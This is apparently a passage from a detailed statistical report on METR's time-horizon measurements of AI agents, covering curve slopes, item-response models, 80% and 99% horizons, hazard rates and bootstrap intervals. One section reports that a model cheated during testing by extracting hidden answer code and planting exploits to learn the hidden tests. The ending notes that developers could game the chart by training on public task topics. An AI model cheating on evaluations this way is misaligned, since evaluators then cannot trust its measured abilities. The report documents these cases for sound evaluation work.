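This happened because an individual agent's slope is hard to estimate. It depends heavily on a few unlikely results, such as failures on easy tasks, and an error in the slope makes predictions worse at every other length. If agents' true slopes are similar, pooling the data gives a better estimate of each one. METR had already found in July 2025 that slopes on its own tasks were consistent across agents of different ability. Barry first tried moving each agent's slope part of the way towards the average. The predictions kept improving as he moved the slopes closer to it, so he ended up using a single slope for all agents.

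The result is a good reason to prefer the shared slope in general, but it is weaker evidence about the horizon of Opus 4.6, because the test scores predictions on all tasks and most are much shorter than 12 hours. If the strongest agents have shallower slopes, a shared slope would underestimate their horizons. METR saw something like this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where human time predicted success well for a weak model and poorly for a strong one. The relationship between length and difficulty weakened as agents saturated the benchmark.

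Correcting for error in the human times also closes most of the gap between the two estimates for Opus 4.6. It shortens the horizon from the shared slope by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, close to the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes from METR's method. Eight hours is a better single TH1.1 figure for Opus 4.6 than 12 hours.

### Letting the agents' results set the difficulty

In their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption, common to every logistic curve, that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI.

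The method draws on item-response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams. An examiner doesn't know in advance how hard each question is or how able each student is, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For example, a question that even good students miss is rated as hard.

Kwa and colleagues borrowed from the same theory but set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time, so they only had to estimate numbers for the agents. For 26 AIs and 228 tasks, that means 52 estimates, two per agent, while the standard method from exam design would need 482. METR's method also gives the horizon directly in hours, and one agent's horizon doesn't change when METR adds another agent. However, the method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log human time, even if the agents' results don't fit that.

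Nguyen and Fithian loosened this in two steps. First they replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α (alpha) is the agent's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline for f, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never fall. All 26 AIs share the same f and the same β. Barry had also tried a spline, but it did no better in his tests. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because he fitted a separate one to each AI model.

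Their other version gives each task its own difficulty. It adds one adjustment to f for the task's family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty and two crosswords can be hard for the same reason. It also allows an agent's repeated runs on a task to agree more often than chance would suggest. They get the success curve by averaging an agent's chance of success at each task length over the whole spread of difficulties.

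They compared both versions with the shared-slope logistic curve on data that they had held out. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until each group had had its turn. They used four measures of error, each with three sets of weights, for a total of twelve scores:

- Two measures, the log score and the Brier score (a squared error), judge the predicted probabilities at every length.
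- Two judge the horizon itself, at 50% and at 80%. The one for the 50% horizon adds the same penalty for every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one.
- The weights count all tasks equally, count all families equally, or follow METR's square-root rule.

Both new versions beat the shared-slope curve on all twelve scores. The shared-slope curve had beaten METR's method on eleven, all except the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. The evidence against METR's method is therefore least clear for the 50% horizon, the number people quote most.

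The improvement came mainly from six AIs of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, the uncertainty range for the difference in scores included zero, and the difference became convincing only when Nguyen and Fithian pooled all the AIs. For the strongest AIs, the curves were nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the earlier part of METR's trend, but little about whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon of eight hours or 12.

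### What one doubling means

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

Suppose an agent's ability grows steadily, fast enough to double its horizon every six months where f has its normal steepness, and that difficulty rises only a fifth as fast in the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. The agent would get through the 3.9 doublings in that stretch in less than five months. Its horizon would seem to jump, although its ability had grown no faster.

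Nguyen and Fithian call this a problem of comparability, because equal steps in the horizon do not represent equal gains in what an AI can do. On their fitted curves, an AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Other jumps of about the same size on METR's chart correspond to much larger differences in the chances of success.

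In METR's January 2026 figures for TH1.1, about 3.1 of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall within the flat stretch, which ends at 30 minutes. More than half of the apparent growth between those two models was therefore in the range where a doubling of human time means least.

METR doesn't use release dates when it fits success curves, so the curve can't create exponential growth by itself, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth. They found that their estimates of ability, α, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly when rescaled to the same axis (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). This match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and their own horizon estimates.

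METR fits its straight line to an agent's results on every task, including the many outside the flat stretch, so the line averages over the bend. METR's chart therefore tracks ability well, and a doubling on it corresponds to a roughly constant gain in ability. But in the flat stretch, a label such as "ten minutes" doesn't reliably give the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f really does bend, the estimate is still a useful measure of ability but should not be called a time horizon.

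They took METR's human times as given, so they can't tell whether the flat stretch comes from the agents or from the timings. The timings may be the cause. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varies a lot from task to task, human time would be a poor guide to difficulty in this range.

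Some of the steep rise in difficulty below two minutes may also come from switching between task sources that contain different kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. On TH1.0, GPT-4 solved 98% of the SWAA tasks but 23% of the HCAST ones. SWAA tasks are single questions, while most HCAST tasks require an agent to work with files and commands.

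The bend matters most for horizons that METR has yet to measure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that f could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the longest human time in TH1.1. If it flattened, a modest gain in ability could raise horizons from days to weeks, and if it steepened, horizons could stall while AI kept improving. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 includes tasks far longer than 30 hours, so the shape of f at those lengths affects how to read their longest horizons.

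## Horizons at 80 percent success and higher

Many uses of AI agents need them to succeed more than half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. It takes them from the same success curve as the 50% horizon, and the formula follows from the curve. The natural logarithm of the odds of success on a task with human time t is β(ln h − ln t). To find the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, set this equal to the log odds of p and solve for t:

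ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

At 50% the fraction is 1, so t equals h, the 50% horizon. At 80% the fraction is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99.

Every horizon except the 50% one depends on the slope β. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.87 per natural-log unit and a tenth when β is 0.6.

Recent models show both kinds of slope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to each model's results on TH1.1, handling the data slightly differently from METR. The last column below gives the formula's results for three of those fits.

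| AI model | Slope per natural-log unit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.01 | 3 hours 38 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 11 hours 4 minutes | 68 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has three times the 50% horizon of Gemini 3 Pro, but its 80% horizon is only about a quarter longer. If all agents had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and both would double equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times on TH1.0, 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. If the shallow slope of Opus 4.6 is real, 80% horizons have recently grown more slowly than 50% horizons.

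### Why the 80% horizon is less certain

Thomas Kwa, in his January 2026 note for METR, called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". He warned that it is not an independent estimate, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. An agent that gets better at long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon as a result.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, and METR has no other results. The curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 52 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. If the agent improves to 35% on the 16-hour tasks and stays at 70% on the one-hour tasks, the 50% horizon rises to almost five hours, but the 80% horizon drops to 22 minutes because the new curve is flatter.

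Kwa recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR hadn't switched, partly because its task suite was too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters and partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

The choice of curve also affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The alternative curves Barry tried for METR raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. For Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, METR's method gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, while the logistic curve with one slope for all agents gives about 96 minutes. The shared slope predicted better in Barry's tests, but this is stronger evidence for its 80% horizons than for its 50% horizons, because most of the tasks are short.

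Failures on very easy tasks, error in the human times and the regularisation mistake all shorten estimated 80% horizons. METR's 80% figures are therefore probably too low, especially those it published before it corrected the mistake.

### A typical task or the average over all tasks

In February 2026 Jonas Moss pointed out that "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean either that an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, or that it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all one-hour tasks, easy and hard.

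Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are harder and divide the odds by five, and a third are easier and multiply them by five. The agent's chances are then 80%, 44% and 95%, which average 73%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour if defined by the typical task, but shorter if defined by average success. At 50% the two definitions agree, because chances of 50%, 17% and 83% still average 50%.

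Moss measured the difference with an item-response model, a method from exam design that Nguyen and Fithian also used. In his version, a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount specific to the task. He estimated that one standard deviation of this random amount makes a task as hard as one 4.7 times longer. At 80% success, his typical and average horizons differed by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his typical horizon was 21 minutes and his average horizon was less than one minute, while METR's figure on TH1.0 was 15 minutes.

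The spread in difficulty explains only part of a gap this large. On a bell curve, 80% of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than the mean, and 4.7^0.84 is 3.7. The average horizon should therefore be at most about four times shorter than the typical one, so other parts of Moss's calculation must account for the rest.

Barry replied that the average is the right quantity. He defines an agent's horizon at success rate p as the task length, in human time, at which the agent has an expected probability p of succeeding in a single attempt. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon by the average success rate over all tasks of a given length. Someone needs to know this average before giving an agent a task whose difficulty for AI is unknown.

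Barry also argued that METR's standard curve already comes close to the average, because METR fits it to every task of a given length. Failures on unusually hard tasks make the curve flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon. His Bayesian analysis of TH1.0, which he had not yet written up, also used the average and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models.

Moss and Barry agreed on the definition but got answers on opposite sides of METR's. Barry guessed that the tasks with estimated human times caused the difference. Moss included them when he measured the spread in difficulty, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences between tasks. Barry calculated horizons using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. If he is right, Moss's average horizons are too short, but neither analysis establishes by how much.

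### Why nobody can fit a 99% horizon yet

Kwa wrote that tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to spot may need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but METR has too few tasks to check that estimate.

Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Three hundred is close to the minimum, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. If each band covered a fourfold range of lengths, a suite stretching from one second to 30 hours would need about 2,500. The tasks must also be diverse and realistic, or the suite could leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in actual use.

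Scoring errors are an even stricter limit, and Kwa said they would have to affect far less than 1% of tasks. If 2% of tasks are broken or unfair, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero.

The same problem arises if agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. With Barry's ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate, the 99% horizon is 2.2 times shorter than without a ceiling for a slope of 0.87 per natural-log unit, and 3.2 times shorter for a slope of 0.6. With a ceiling of 99%, there is no 99% horizon. Both ceilings fit the human failure rates that Barry started from, so the result at 99% depends on which one is chosen.

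### Assuming a constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a shortcut that would avoid most of this. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

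An agent with a half-life of one day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Success might decline this way because a long task is a chain of smaller ones and agents rarely recover from a mistake in any of them.

The curve has one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 as long. Ord judged by eye that the curve fitted METR's TH1.0 data about as well as the logistic one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, not far from the 0.32 he expected. But if Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1, the curve gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

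Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6 by Ord's account, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and that the risk for humans declines faster.

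The table shows what each curve gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.87 per natural-log unit | 2 hours 26 minutes | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per natural-log unit | 1 hour 11 minutes | 20 seconds |

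The 80% horizons differ by a factor of three and the 99% horizons by a factor of 30. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, although the Weibull gave 99% horizons 20 times shorter. Ord found the Weibull slightly more plausible but considered 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

### What repeated runs can show

Ord's withdrawal may have gone too far. He had noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a declining one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. Its failure rate on each task is constant, but the long tasks it completes are nearly all from the easier half. A curve through the averages therefore falls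 steeply and then levels off, as if the agent became more reliable the longer it worked.

Zhao proved in a November 2026 preprint that this ambiguity is general. Zhao assumed that the risk on each task follows a Weibull curve with the same k, multiplied by a factor for the task's difficulty. A logistic success curve with slope β per natural-log unit is then compatible with any k equal to β or higher. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.8 would look identical whether the failure rate within each task was falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). Hamilton's low values of k therefore cannot show that agents become more reliable as they work.

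Repeated runs on the same task reveal k when compared with single runs on longer tasks. If an agent's failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed. In general, the chance that two runs on a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times longer. That is 1.4 times longer if k is 2 and four times longer if k is 0.5.

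Agents are very consistent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao found no AI model for which the 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so the repeated runs gave no evidence of a declining failure rate. For the five models on TH1.0 with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the intervals lay entirely above 1, which suggests a rising failure rate. For this result, Zhao used only pairs of runs launched at different times, so a fault shared by one batch couldn't produce the agreement between runs.

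The TH1.1 results depend on the human completion times. Nine of the ten models with horizons that long had intervals above 1 when the analysis included all tasks, but none did when it included only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

Zhao's method also needs several assumptions that cannot be verified with METR's data. The runs must be independent once the task is fixed, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Interpreting k as a change during a task also requires that a one-hour task be like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, a k above 1 could mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Zhao proposed testing this last assumption by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. Zhao also disclosed that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code.

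## Putting an interval around one agent's horizon

METR uses the bootstrap to compute the 95% interval around each horizon. It has no second suite of tasks to compare with, so it draws tasks at random from the suite it has.

An agent's results come in groups, because runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to families. The bootstrap therefore has three levels. For one agent on TH1.1 it works like this:

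1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families turn up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, as many as the family contains.
3. For each task drawn, draw the agent's runs on it in the same way.
4. Recompute the tasks' weights for the new collection.
5. Fit the success curve to the new collection and record the 50% horizon.
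6. Repeat all of this 10,000 times, as Kwa and colleagues did, sort the horizons, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The 95% interval is the range of those that remain.

Redrawing the runs accounts for chance, since the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Redrawing the tasks accounts for which examples METR happened to include within a family, such as particular crosswords. Redrawing the families accounts for which kinds of task METR happened to include, such as whether it used crosswords at all.

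### Why whole families go in or out together

A hypothetical suite has 80 tasks of similar length in 20 families of four, and an agent solves either every task in a family or none. It solves ten families, so its success rate is 50%. A bootstrap that drew individual tasks would treat the results as 80 independent observations, giving the success rate a standard error (the typical size of its error) of √(0.25/80), or 5.6 percentage points. But there are only 20 independent observations, one per family, so the correct standard error is √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points. Drawing tasks instead of families would make the interval half as wide as it should be.

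METR's square-root weights do not solve this problem. They limit how much a large family counts towards the horizon, but they do not show how the horizon would differ if METR had chosen other families.

The chance that a given family is left out of all 79 draws is (78/79)^79, or about 37%. It appears exactly once in another 37% of resamples and at least twice in the remaining 26%. This hardly affects the estimated horizon if the family contains short tasks that the agent always solves. But if it contains several of the suite's longest tasks and the agent fails them, the estimated horizon is longer in resamples that omit the family and shorter in those that include it more than once.

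The effect is largest for the strongest agents. Suppose an agent's only failures on long tasks are in three families. The chance that a resample omits all three is (76/79)^79, or nearly 5%. In those resamples the agent has solved every long task, so the fitted horizon can be far longer than any task in the suite. The top 2.5% of horizons would come mostly from these resamples, so they would set the upper limit of the interval. With failures in four families, the chance drops to 1.6%, and the upper limit would usually come from a resample with at least one long-task failure.

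### How wide the intervals are

METR published the intervals for the first four AI models below in January 2026, before it corrected the mistake in its curve fitting. Lee read the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 off METR's page in April. The interval for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes second-hand from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report. The last two columns give the ratio of the estimate to the lower limit and the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate.

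| AI model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TH1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.0 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
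| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

These widths come from the two older suites and don't apply to the November 2026 estimates by Kinniment and colleagues, who used much longer tasks.

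For models up to GPT-5, the upper and lower limits are each about a factor of two from the estimate. On TH1.0, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate, and the additional long tasks in TH1.1 cut that to 2.3 times. But the upper limit for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 was 5.5 times its estimate. The width of the interval therefore depends on where the horizon lies relative to the tasks. In METR's January figures for TH1.1, OpenAI's o3 has the narrowest interval in proportion to its horizon. Its horizon is 121 minutes, with plenty of tasks on both sides, and its interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes, a factor of 2.7. The interval for GPT-4 spans a factor of 4.3, probably because its horizon falls where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so small changes in its results move the horizon a long way.

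METR doesn't treat the upper limits as serious possibilities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR said when it published the TH1.0 estimate for Opus 4.5 that the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited data. TH1.1 later lowered that limit to about 12 hours. About Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

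METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" because the estimate had reached the length beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The lower limit of the interval is 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a statistical lower bound.

### Why the upper limit is further away

Part of the lopsidedness comes from stating the limits in hours when horizons differ by multiples. An error of a factor of two in either direction around 12 hours gives a range of 6 to 24 hours, which extends 6 hours below the estimate and 12 above it. This fully explains the lopsidedness for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose limits are about the same factor above and below the estimate.

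For Opus 4.6, the lower bound is the point estimate divided by 2.4, and the upper bound is the estimate multiplied by 5.5. A shorter horizon would conflict with the model's many successes on tasks of several hours. There is little evidence against a much longer one, because the suite has few tasks at those lengths and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability.

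The slope of the success curve adds to the problem. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, or odds of 3 to 1. Its horizon is then 4 × 3^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope per natural-log unit. A slope of 0.75 gives a horizon of 17 hours. A resample with a slope 0.3 steeper lowers the horizon to 11 hours, while one 0.3 flatter raises it to 46 hours. Equal errors in either direction therefore produce a long upper tail of horizons.

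This also means that a narrower interval isn't always a better measurement. The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although its horizon is longer and even fewer tasks are near that length. Beyond the longest few tasks, the width depends largely on the fitted slopes, and a steeper curve gives a narrower interval without any additional evidence.

### What the interval describes

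The interval includes variation from the choice of tasks, so it is much wider than the spread METR would see if it reran the same agent on the same tasks.

In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran five AI models on the TH1.0 tasks with both. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, a difference of 7%, while the top of its interval was nearly 12 times the bottom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes to 59. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed the most, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These differences reflect both the new software and chance variation between runs, so chance alone would probably produce smaller ones.

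METR made the same comparison for three models on the TH1.1 tasks, and the horizons agreed even more closely. The two horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3.

But the interval may be too narrow for a suite with different kinds of tasks. METR pointed out that its TH1.1 estimates generally fell within the TH1.0 intervals, but this is a weak test, because 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks were already in TH1.0, though 53 of those had been revised. Even so, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old interval's lower limit of 4.0.

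The bootstrap assumes that the 79 families are a random sample from a larger population of tasks, but METR has never drawn tasks that way. METR says it had no rigid selection criteria when it updated the suite, and the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So "another draw of tasks like these" is only vaguely defined, and the precise limits of an interval can hide that.

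### Repeated runs on the same task

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs on a task are unanimous, when about 60% would be if the runs were independent. The 60% is high because even independent runs would usually agree on tasks much easier or much harder than those at an agent's horizon, and most tasks are like that.

The contrast is greater near the horizon. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success on every task there, six runs would all agree on only about 3% of the tasks. METR's GPT-5 runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

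Nguyen and Fithian handled this with a beta-binomial model. In an ordinary binomial model, each run is a toss of the same coin, which lands heads with a known probability. In a beta-binomial model, each task gets a coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, and every run on that task tosses that coin. The beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, describes the mix of biases in the bag. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how varied the biases are and equals the correlation between any two runs on the same task. When ρ is close to 0, the coins are nearly alike and the runs are nearly independent. When ρ is close to 1, almost every coin lands either nearly always heads or nearly always tails.

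If ρ is 0.5 and the coins average 50% heads, six runs all give the same result 45% of the time, instead of 3% for independent runs. For estimating the average, n runs are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a ρ of 0.5, six runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent runs, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, each of an AI model's runs on one task therefore counts for less as the number of runs grows.

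Running agents more often would do little to narrow METR's wide intervals, judging by a rough calculation based on its finding about GPT-5. Suppose that near the horizon an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. The success rate then has a variance of 0.167 across tasks, and chance adds 0.014 when each task is run six times. Doubling the runs to 12 would lower the 0.014 to 0.007 and narrow the interval on the success rate by 2%. Even unlimited runs would narrow it by only 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%.

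### Comparing two agents

METR can sometimes tell two AI models apart even when their intervals overlap, because it tests them on the same tasks. Critics of its chart sometimes argue that it can't, which would be true if each model had its own set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizons are highly correlated, because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty, and a sample that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon at once. For the same reason, they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon.

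A fair comparison uses the same resampled tasks for both agents:

1. Draw families and tasks once, as in the ordinary bootstrap, and use that collection for both agents.
2. Draw each agent's runs on those tasks separately.
3. Fit a curve to each agent's results and divide one horizon by the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratio.

If the whole interval for the ratio is above 1, the agent with the longer horizon is very probably better on tasks of this kind, even if the two agents' separate intervals overlap.

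On TH1.1, the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes and the one for o3 from 74 to 201 minutes. Their estimates differ by a factor of two. If each interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.4, so the two models could be equally good. If the errors are instead assumed to have a correlation of 0.5, it runs from 1.2 to 3.5, and o3 is clearly ahead. Any correlation above about 0.2 would be enough to put o3 clearly ahead. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different AI models complete, but part of that arises because every model does better on short tasks than on long ones.

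Testing models on the same tasks isn't enough to distinguish those with very close horizons. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, but by the same calculation, the true ratio could be slightly below 1 even if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

METR used the same principle when it compared its two sets of testing software. The intervals for o3 on the TH1.0 tasks look almost the same, at 49 to 171 minutes with Vivaria and 39 to 150 minutes with Inspect. METR then compared the success rates task by task with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched results is larger than expected by chance. Both o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. The intervals didn't show this difference because most of their width came from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both tests.

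### What resampling leaves out

The bootstrap resamples METR's results but keeps every decision METR made in producing them. Each task has the same human time in all 10,000 resamples, so the interval's width doesn't account for errors in those times. METR also fits the same kind of curve to every resample, which is why Nguyen and Fithian's curves could move some horizons outside METR's intervals.

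An agent's measured horizon also depends on how well METR sets it up. Before the main test, METR tries each AI model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that lets it act, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It later checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Another team could make different choices and get a different horizon, as GPT-4o's drop from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 suggests. Setup errors mostly make the measured horizon too short, because a bad setup makes an agent fail tasks it could have done, while a good one can't give it abilities it lacks.

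Scoring became a serious problem in June 2026. METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release and found that the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

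Suppose an agent honestly solves 60% of the tasks of a certain length, cheats on 20% and fails the other 20%. Its success rate is 60% if METR counts cheating as failure, 80% if it counts cheating as success, and 75% if it drops those runs. METR has to choose one of these rules before it fits the curve. The bootstrap then produces an interval around the resulting horizon, but that interval doesn't reflect how much the horizon would change under another rule. Cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success in every resample.

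Resampling cannot add a kind of task that the suite lacks, so if none of the 79 families requires persuading a colleague, none of the resamples will either. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks seldom have automatic scoring and often involve other people or AI agents, limited resources and conditions that change during the work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, whereas the widest interval in the table, for Opus 4.6, spans a factor of 13, or just over one order of magnitude.

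## Too few long tasks, and changes in which tasks are included

The bootstrap can only reuse tasks that METR already has, and METR has few long ones. TH1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and half of them were RE-Bench problems. TH1.1 has 31, of which 26 take people eight to 16 hours and five take 16 to 30 hours.

METR's 228 tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human time. An even spread would put about 14 tasks in each doubling of that time, but there are only five between 16 and 30 hours, which is almost a full doubling. There are no results beyond 30 hours, so any longer horizon comes from extending the fitted curve.

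When few tasks lie near an agent's horizon, each one has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose an agent solves 7 of the 14 tasks near its horizon, and an improved version solves 8. The odds of success rise from 7:7 to 8:6, a factor of 1.33. If the slope is 0.87 per natural-log unit, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.33^(1/0.87), or about 1.4. The table gives the growth for other numbers of tasks and for a shallower slope.

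| Tasks near the horizon | Growth in horizon from solving one more, slope 0.87 | Growth in horizon from solving one more, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 14 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 | 1.17 times | 1.25 times |
| 100 | 1.05 times | 1.07 times |

These figures are somewhat too high for a real estimate, because METR fits the curve to all of an agent's results and the shorter tasks help constrain it. But even with 30 tasks near the horizon, one more success can lengthen it by a sixth or more.

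### The complaint that the chart is easy to game

In December 2025, an online critic pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which TH1.0 has only 14 tasks. The topics of the HCAST tasks are public, so a company could write training problems on the same topics or buy them from a data vendor. A couple of extra successes would then lengthen its model's horizon considerably.

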